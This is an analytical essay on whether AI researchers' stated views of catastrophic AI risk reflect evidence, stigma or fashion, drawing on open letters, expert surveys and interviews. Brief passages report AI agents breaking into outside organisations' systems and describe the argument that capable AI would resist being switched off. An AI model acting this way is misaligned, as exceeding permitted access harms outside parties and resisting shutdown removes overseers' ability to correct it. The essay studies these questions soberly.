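In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had left Google, and explained that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. By January 2024, when he lectured to a university course, he seemed sure that everything would soon go terribly wrong, according to *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024).

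Eight years earlier, according to Khatchadourian's article, Hinton had told Bostrom at a 2015 meeting in London that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". Asked whether people could control it, he replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton was therefore already willing to say in front of a reporter that he doubted people could control a superior machine, and his forecast later changed much more than his view of the danger.

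Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had revised their estimates of when human-level AI might arrive, from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. On his blog he wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years, partly from Russell's book, but had not taken them seriously until after ChatGPT appeared. He thought this was partly because he wanted to see his own work as beneficial. If so, he had avoided becoming worried rather than hidden a worry from his colleagues.

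On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. The statement contained no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

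The organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. They wanted to overcome this difficulty and create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. They were in effect trying to end any pluralistic ignorance, though they could not tell from the signatures how many people had been worried all along.

### A call for prohibition, then a request from inside the companies

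In 2015 Alexander wrote that both sides thought anyone who demanded bans on AI research was an idiot. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the cautious 2015 letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed. The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures, but anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

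In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. This was close to the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel had doubted. Because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it did not call for a pause.

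John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reason goes beyond the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky described in his essay on fire alarms. A company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors even if nobody ridicules it. It has to know that its competitors are willing to slow down too, and that they know it is willing.

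Other signatories gave evidence as their reason for signing. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist with a decade in the field, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still called the recent pace "a shock". These comments support the view that the signatories had learned something. But they come from people who chose both to sign and to explain why, and 1,095 signatories left no comment.

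### Researchers who remain unpersuaded

LeCun has seen the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and has drawn a different conclusion. He dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction in October 2026, and he had held the same view in 2015, long before he chaired AMI Labs. That is fairly good evidence that the opinion didn't come from his position at the company, although he was running Facebook's AI laboratory in 2015 and so already had an employer to consider.

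Dietterich has also been consistent. He signed the 2015 letter as AAAI's president. A year later he expressed doubt about an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test for one. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

By September 2026 the critics were responding to real incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention. For UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the University of Washington's press office asked five of the university's researchers how alarming they found the break-ins. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was somewhat alarmed that companies were running complex, connected systems without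 standard safeguards, but she was not worried about "an anthropomorphized runaway AI". She said that others were sensationalising outcomes that did not surprise security experts. Noah Smith, also a computer scientist, said that the public had heard about a beast getting out of its cage but did not know enough about the cage. What happened depended on the tools and permissions each system had, so the incidents might show an important new capability without showing the wider danger that people inferred.

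The legal scholar Ryan Calo, who co-wrote the 2016 AI100 report, was a little suspicious of the timing and wondered whether OpenAI wanted to seem as frightening as its rival, but he still found the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah partly agreed with critics who think the big laboratories use such fears to distract from present harms, but he also agreed with Hinton about security threats and feared that people might have no time to react. Aylin Caliskan said that anyone who connects complex systems should expect unforeseen problems by default.

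Fear of discussing danger does not easily explain these answers. The five described serious risks under their own names, but most treated them as familiar problems of security, oversight and corporate behaviour. Roesner's own specialty is solving problems of this kind, though that does not make her wrong. The incidents can be ordinary security failures and still give some information about what a more capable system might do.

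### A stigma lifting, new evidence or a new fashion

The idea that a stigma was lifting fits 2015 and 2016 best. Davison apologised for his opinion, Russell's senior colleagues would speak only in private, and some AAAI members objected to Bostrom having a platform at all. The idea also fits the mild 2015 letter, because Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich could sign it without giving up their doubts. It fits Hinton less well, because he had already spoken about the control problem in 2015, and in 2023 he said he wanted to be free of concern for his employer's interests, not of his colleagues' ridicule.

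Hinton and Bengio are the best evidence that researchers updated rationally, because both gave up long timelines after seeing much stronger systems. Chan and Rahtz described the same kind of surprise in 2026. LeCun's and Ng's doubts do not refute this explanation, since people can see the same system and disagree about whether its methods lead to general intelligence. Etzioni later proposed warning signs in advance, as a way to test whether researchers are updating. A commenter in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that if AGI might follow soon after the signs, people should start worrying well before they see them.

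The events of 2023 happened too close together to show whether researchers spoke about extinction risk because of new evidence or because doing so had become acceptable. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, Hinton spoke about his change of mind on 1 May, and the extinction statement appeared on 30 May. A researcher who signed it had seen a startling new system and an eminent colleague's change of mind within 11 weeks. Hinton's opinion was itself evidence, because he knew a great deal about neural networks, so someone who followed him might have been updating sensibly rather than giving in to pressure.

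The third possibility is that worry became fashionable, which created its own pressure to conform. This does not explain why Russell, McAllester or Legg spoke, since doing so brought them little credit at the time. It is more plausible for people who joined in 2023, when concern became "the biggest meme in AI", and for some of the company employees in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who saw those names could sign without fear, and may have felt that refusing would look strange.

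Any such pressure probably differed between workplaces. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* reports that critics of the new warnings in 2023 used words such as "hysteria" and "alarmism", and in 2026 Roesner and Smith could play down the runaway-AI reading on their own university's website. A young researcher at Anthropic might hesitate to call extinction risk absurd, while one in a university department might hesitate to call it likely. Signatures cannot show either kind of hesitation, because nobody publishes who declined to sign or why.

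## What AI researchers say in surveys

A confidential survey can reach researchers who would never sign an open letter, and it makes an unpopular answer less risky because no colleague, employer or journalist learns who gave it. If researchers express more or less concern in a confidential survey than they do in public, the pursuit of respectability may explain the difference.

Confidentiality doesn't remove every pressure. A respondent may want to look sensible to the people running the survey, or may avoid an uncomfortable thought, as Bengio believed he had done for years. Most researchers also decline to answer. Disputes about these surveys therefore mainly concern who replied and how the questions affected the answers.

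### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace, who disputed Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms, has led the best-known survey of the field four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round, they listed everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They offered each person $50 for about 15 minutes' work, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In the end, 2,778 researchers took part.

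Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that someone would eventually build such machines and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For these, they did not have to assume that the machines would be built.

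| Outcome in the 2023 question | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% | 2,704 |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% | 661 |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% | 655 |

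The median in the third row is twice the median in the second, which looks illogical. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the second row. The discrepancy arises mostly because people answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% in the second row and 51% in the third, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. That four-point difference is small enough to be chance, so the shares are a better guide to opinion than the medians that made the headlines.

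Many optimistic respondents also saw a serious risk from AI. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group made up roughly a third of the whole sample.

Earlier survey answers bear on whether a stigma was lifting. In 2016, when Ng and Etzioni were publicly playing down the danger, half of the researchers who answered Grace's survey already gave at least a 5% chance, the median, of an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. Ng and Etzioni could have been sincere, since they could have belonged to the other half, but the result suggests that they were poor guides to what the profession thought. A separate survey of 524 respondents in 2019 produced a lower median of 2%.

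ChatGPT, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement all came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Public alarm grew, but in the confidential responses the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, even though respondents now expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. If public alarm had grown mainly because researchers across the field discovered a new danger, these probabilities should have risen. The results fit better with people who were already worried becoming less restrained about saying so. It's also possible that a few eminent people changed their minds and the average researcher did not.

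Support for safety research grew mostly before ChatGPT's release. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

The results of the 2024 round came out in 2026. Over half of the 1,580 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. One of the 2023 wordings had already produced 51%, so the new figure shows greater concern only if the answers to the other wordings rose too.

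### Who replied

About 15% of the researchers whose addresses worked took part in the 2023 survey. If 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, they made up about 6% of everyone the invitation reached. The share of all those researchers who held this view could then be anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondents agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires evidence about why people responded.

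Some people declined to take part because of their opinions. Dietterich told Scientific American that he decided not to participate after reading the questions, because many of them came from the perspective of "AI-doomer" existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the sample would lean towards junior people and those keen to have their voices heard.

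Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But seniority made little difference to how people judged the risk. People in industry were also under-represented, which matters more for the study of respectability because company employees may find it hardest to speak freely in public.

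Grace answers the charge of bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit on reaching the word "extinction". Of those who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which is well known for its pessimism about AI. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

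Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or only "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's, and few of them can have taken the survey to spread a warning.

A rough calculation shows how much bias it would take to change the result. Suppose researchers whose estimate is above some threshold are k times as likely to respond as the rest. If a share s of the respondents is above the threshold, the share among everyone invited is

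s / (s + k(1 − s))

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. The table shows the results of applying the formula to these figures.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to respond (k) | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
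| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 32% | 17% |

The well-known median of 5% is sensitive to response bias. If worried researchers were only 1.4 times as likely as others to respond, the median for the whole population would be below 5%. The claim that practically no serious AI researcher sees a grave danger is much harder to defend. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, about one researcher in six would still give at least 10%. A bias that large is hard to believe, given Grace's results for people who had hardly considered the subject.

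But the respondents whose answers show that activists didn't produce the median had, by their own account, barely thought about the question. Only about one respondent in ten had given the social effects of such machines a great deal of thought. The others may have written "5%" as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

### What a stated probability means

People find it hard to state small probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI researchers might be prone to the same error. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that respondents who had thought most about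 the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. The first argument holds only if respondents have a number in mind before they type. The second is weaker than it looks, because people who already fear AI are more likely to have thought about it.

The questions also covered more than extinction. AI Impacts concedes that many respondents may have had other disasters in mind, such as a permanent loss of human power, and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary. When Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction by 2100, the median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) said 0.38%.

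Dietterich's complaint that respondents had to assume superhuman machines would arrive applies only to the first of the four questions in the earlier table. Larger shares of respondents answered 10% or more on the other three, so the assumption probably didn't inflate the result. He also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, and there is no way to check this from the survey, since nobody had to give reasons. The answers are good evidence of what researchers are willing to say confidentially, but much poorer evidence of how dangerous AI is.

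### Asking for one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from people with recent AI papers in an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", had no list of options, and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

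The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype accounted for 5.1%, alignment and control for 4.0% and existential risk for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the existential risk figure as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. Karanam, the main coder of the replies, went further in the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey "suggests not".

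That answer doesn't follow, because what a person worries about most doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher might give a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century and also know that criminals are using AI to defraud pensioners today. Grace would count her among the more worried respondents, but the UCL team might well record fraud as her greatest worry. Etzioni had made a similar mistake in 2016, when he treated answers about dates as evidence of how dangerous respondents thought AI was.

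There is direct evidence that the same people can give both kinds of answer. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. So a sample whose median estimate of extinction-type risk was 5% still put misinformation first, just as the UCL sample put everyday harms ahead of extinction. The general mood was also similar in the two surveys. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

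The 3% figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent, coded under "safety", wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12%, or less if they overlap, since the coders could assign up to three categories to each reply. Not all of these people feared anything like extinction, so the true share who did lies somewhere between 3% and 12%. At the upper end, it would be similar to the share for malicious use. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

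The UCL question does show that few researchers bring up extinction unprompted. Someone who had seen only the letters and headlines of 2023 would probably have guessed that many more did. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, a mixed view that seldom makes a researcher well known. That was about twice the share among the public.

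Researchers in companies were more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry, 7% against 4%, which is relevant to the hypothesis that the field inflates its claims. A confidential survey lets employees criticise company marketing that they wouldn't criticise in public. But some of them may have meant exaggerated fears, because the sample reply in this category complained about both people who overhype AI and people who see it as evil. Answers differed more by opinion about AGI than by employer. Among researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did.

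### The quarrel over method

Each team has criticised the other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey comes from an organisation focused on existential risk and treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for the probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. The point about variety is only partly fair, because Grace and colleagues published the whole spread of answers and stressed how wide it was. But requiring respondents to give a probability of extinction doesn't show whether they would have raised the subject themselves.

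The dispute also involves funding. Open Philanthropy, which has supported a lot of work on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace's survey. Grace replies that such funding was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias in order to introduce it. The UCL team also had a point of view. The team opens its paper by saying that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, and Karanam describes existential risk as growing out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". Neither leaning shows that anyone distorted the data, but each team wrote the question most likely to bring out what it thought others were missing.

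AI Impacts in turn gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, against 15% for its own, while O'Donovan and colleagues put the UCL rate at 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because the 7.6% counts everybody who started the survey and the 4% counts only the responses that the team analysed. AI Impacts' 15% leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work. The table gives both surveys' response rates as shares of all the addresses each team wrote to.

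| | UCL survey, 2024 | Expert Survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 7.6% (7,595) | 16.3% (3,270) |
| Finished | 5.3% (5,318) | 13.2% (2,650) |
| Analysed | 4.3% (4,260) | 13.8% (2,778) |

Grace's survey did at least twice as well on every line, probably in large part because she paid people. In a small trial before the main survey, payment raised the response rate substantially. The UCL team offered no payment. AI Impacts' most serious criticism is that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. Two further complaints, about an opaque choice of population and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed forms, carry less weight now because the 2026 paper explains how the team chose the authors and says that the team kept only completed forms whose respondents had clicked "yes" to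 a consent question.

A low response rate doesn't show which way a sample is skewed. An unpaid survey from a department that studies the social side of technology may attract people who care about bias and jobs, just as a survey by Grace may attract people who care about extinction. Agreement between the two surveys on misinformation and general optimism is therefore stronger evidence than either survey's result alone.

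### Unfamiliar arguments

Researchers may be unworried because they don't know the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he had emailed. Most were academics. He asked how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research and how much they agreed with statements about risk.

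Many of the experts surveyed knew little about AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who were more familiar with these concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

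Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are worried read about the subject. And about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to, who already knew the terms and worried about the risks as part of their work.

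He also ran a small experiment that counts against his explanation. Participants read one of four short texts, including Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern and a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed their opinions much. Five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect Russell's summary to have changed opinions more than the news article did.

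Knowing these terms is partly a sign of belonging to a community. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", another term on the list, and a capable engineer could have a considered view of AI risk without having heard of it. Using the vocabulary to measure expertise is close to what Yampolskiy did when he classed accomplished AI researchers as the "wrong experts".

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. A journalist could accurately quote someone who holds both views on either side of the argument.

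### Doubts about scaling and about speed

Surveys have found that the average researcher is more cautious about AI capability than the companies are. The AAAI surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, and 76% of them thought that scaling current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. In Field's sample, only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce it. Yet 51% of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AGI to come from methods that nobody has invented yet.

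The companies' greater confidence could be exaggeration, but the people building the largest systems may also have known things that a typical AAAI member did not. All three surveys predate the systems of 2026, so doubts that were reasonable in 2024 may no longer be reasonable.

Opinion about the pace of development seems to have shifted. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026, Digital Journal) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the two surveys were comparable, support for slowing down grew from about a third to more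 than half in three years. That comparison is doubtful, because a question about "frontier" development singles out a few large companies, and an academic may be happier to slow those down than the whole field. The result does fit with *Pacing the Frontier*, in which company employees said something similar under their own names in July 2026.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

None of the results so far shows pluralistic ignorance, which requires researchers to be wrong about one another's views. Grace and colleagues asked a related question about how far "people's concerns" about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of respondents said to a large extent or almost entirely. Many researchers thus seem to think other people's fears come largely from ignorance, even though most of the sample gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.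 But "people" most naturally means the public, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of other researchers' concerns.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their own opinions on disputed questions and predicted how the rest of the community would answer. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports that these predictions were often wrong. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practical problems, and underestimated how many valued insights from linguistics and other disciplines.

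This is pluralistic ignorance about capability, and it would tend to inflate claims about capability, because researchers who doubted the power of scaling would have felt more isolated than they were. The survey ran a few months before ChatGPT was released. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target population took part, so the size of the error among NLP researchers as a whole is uncertain.

On risk, 36% of the same respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents who held this view were in the minority, but any who believed they were nearly alone were badly mistaken.

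## What researchers say in interviews and after leaving

A survey can show that a researcher gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, but not whether she would tell her head of department. Interviewers can ask about that and about how researchers decide what to promise. But most interviewees have volunteered, and some may describe the pressure on their colleagues more readily than the pressure on themselves.

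### What it takes to win a grant

For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2020, 19 of them from a single AI and robotics centre run by two universities. Galanos asked what they thought AI was, what they thought of the promises surrounding it and how they funded their work. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding.

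One interviewee, who worked on robots and virtual environments, described what happened to a colleague, a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot to help autistic children with social interaction. She and others warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices. But before he could apply to an outside funder, he had to get through an internal competition whose reviewers, social scientists, wanted speech interaction in the plan. She said they would not let him through without it and "were essentially asking him to overpromise."

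A specialist in construction engineering said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it wasn't AI. Some researchers had stopped calling their work AI to protect their funding after the field's crash in the 1980s, and now others had to use the term for the same reason.

An oceanographer benefited from funders' overconfidence in machine learning without having to exaggerate anything himself. He thought many funders believed that machine learning could simply give them the solution to a problem, which was "not really the case". Their belief helped him get money for basic research that a company would have considered too far-fetched, so he had little reason to correct it.

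Not every funder rewards exaggeration. A professor who worked on conversational AI told Galanos that reviewers for Britain's engineering research council objected when applicants oversold their work, and wanted a concrete problem and a plausible method. In her experience, the European Research Council wanted vision, and she had never won one of its grants because a problem she already knew how to solve wasn't visionary enough. She therefore had reason to sound modest in one application and bold in another, as the mixed hypothesis predicts. The psychologist's story suggests that researchers inflate their claims for assessors who can't judge what is feasible. What a funder asks for must also matter, because scientists review applications for the European council too.

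An AI researcher who had worked in the field since the 1980s thought it unfair to treat the famous early statements of Newell, Simon and McCarthy as predictions. He saw them as "motivational statements" meant to make people want to join in, which more careful wording would not have done. This plausibly describes some laboratory talk, but it fits Simon and Newell's forecasts badly, since they set a ten-year deadline. The researcher also worried that politicians would take similar statements about deep learning literally.

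Galanos also concludes that past disappointments have made AI communities largely avoid statements about the future. One roboticist who knew the history of the Lighthill report said he would rather "we didn't make wild promises when not necessary". This somewhat supports the idea that failure taught researchers caution. But most of the sample belonged to one centre in Britain, where the Lighthill report did the most damage, and the interviews ended before ChatGPT.

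### Playing AI down

Researchers who use AI in medicine often complain that other people exaggerate it. Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick interviewed 18 university researchers in Britain and Canada in 2019 for *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (2020). The interviewers had planned to ask about research ethics, but 13 of the 18 researchers talked about hype. They objected both to the hope that AI would transform medicine and to the fear that robots would tell people what to do. They preferred to describe AI as an ordinary research tool. One called machine learning "a bit of a step forward", and another thought AI was mostly a new brand for mathematics and statistics.

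Samuel and colleagues call this attitude epistemic modesty, meaning that researchers admit how uncertain their own field is. People who use a method every day see it fail, while outsiders mostly hear about its successes, so the two groups can honestly disagree without researchers necessarily trying to look respectable.

Some interviewees still reasoned in ways that lowered their estimates of AI's capability or risk. One thought it very unlikely that robots would take over the world because so much about AI's capabilities was uncertain. But uncertainty is a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, including bad ones, and does not by itself make any of them unlikely. Another had noticed that people stop calling something AI once it works, which means that AI will always disappoint them. When he trained, his teachers gave spelling checkers as an example of what AI might do one day.

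The study was a small pilot. In Britain, 10 of the 58 researchers invited agreed to take part, and those annoyed by newspaper coverage may have been more likely to agree.

For *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about how they write and communicate amid hype. Most had doctorates and worked in higher education, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Communication challenges in the fast-paced world of AI and machine learning*. The interviewees said that news coverage often amplified inflated expectations and unrealistic fears, and that the public's ideas about AI came partly from films such as *The Terminator*. They also described moving from one conference deadline to the next and publishing faster at the expense of rigour.

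Some interviewees blamed their own field for hype, as well as the press and Hollywood. One of the health researchers complained of the bravado of computer scientists who told doctors they would become irrelevant, and another worried that people called their work AI research because the label attracted money. In *AI Through the Experts' Eyes*, a book based on the larger set of interviews, Gallagher also attributes hype to sources inside and outside the field.

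People can also gain standing by criticising hype. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors who worked on AI in New York. The interviewees contrasted their own work with that of the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco, which helped them present New York as a legitimate place to invest. They also used the same visions of a world transformed by AI as the people they criticised, and profited from them.

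This is close to a textbook case of boundary-work. An investor in a New York start-up needs AI to be important enough to make money and the start-up to look more sensible than its rivals. He can make both points by mocking San Francisco. The interviewees were mostly business people and engineers, so academics may behave differently. But the study gives reason not to conclude that the field is modest just because many people in AI denounce hype.

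### Ninety-seven conversations about risk

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences the year before, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Gates asked when AGI might arrive and then presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both.

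None of the core questions concerned reputation or colleagues' reactions, but Gates asked many of the researchers whether they would consider working on the problem. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. These answers are the closest the main findings come to career pressure. The others said that they had different priorities or skills, that they wanted to see the danger in present systems first, or that they were too far from the forefront to help. Many researchers assumed that governments, the leading companies or somebody else was already dealing with the problem.

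Fear of ridicule is not among these common reasons, which is evidence against the idea that most researchers were secretly alarmed and afraid to say so. A milder effect is still possible, because a researcher who worries about what colleagues would think can easily say she has other priorities, and may believe it.

Many of the researchers also seem to have had no settled opinion to hide. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of those also estimated when it might. The analysts checked four of these transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation. Preference falsification requires an existing preference, and these researchers were apparently still forming theirs as they talked.

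Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Field's short texts had hardly changed anyone's mind. The difference may be that a conversation lets a sceptic raise objections and hear replies. But Gates's participants were judging their own change of mind and reporting it to the project that had interviewed them.

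### Arguing about extinction among deep-learning researchers

David Krueger entered the field during the deep-learning boom of the early 2010s and studied in Montreal, where Bengio taught. In 2026 he published a memoir about trying to interest other researchers in the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

Krueger had expected Stuart Russell's support to settle whether serious scientists held this view. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. But the people around Krueger dismissed Russell as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for symbolic AI. They excluded him from the relevant experts without denying that he had expertise, and Yampolskiy later treated AI researchers who didn't work on safety similarly.

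The label was inaccurate, because Russell had published on machine learning himself, including a paper with Andrew Ng in 2000. It was also mostly irrelevant, because his main argument was that a very capable machine with a badly chosen objective would be hard to control, whether it used rules or neural networks. A specialist in neural networks might well have been better, though, at judging how soon they would improve.

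By about 2016, Krueger met less open mockery, although some hostility remained. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they typically said that was cool and described their own research. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and politely changing the subject.

Krueger admits that he still doesn't know what was going on in these conversations. The strangers may have been embarrassed, or found the subject remote and assumed, like many of Gates's interviewees, that others were dealing with it. His memoir is good evidence of how colleagues reacted to him, but only weak evidence of their reasons.

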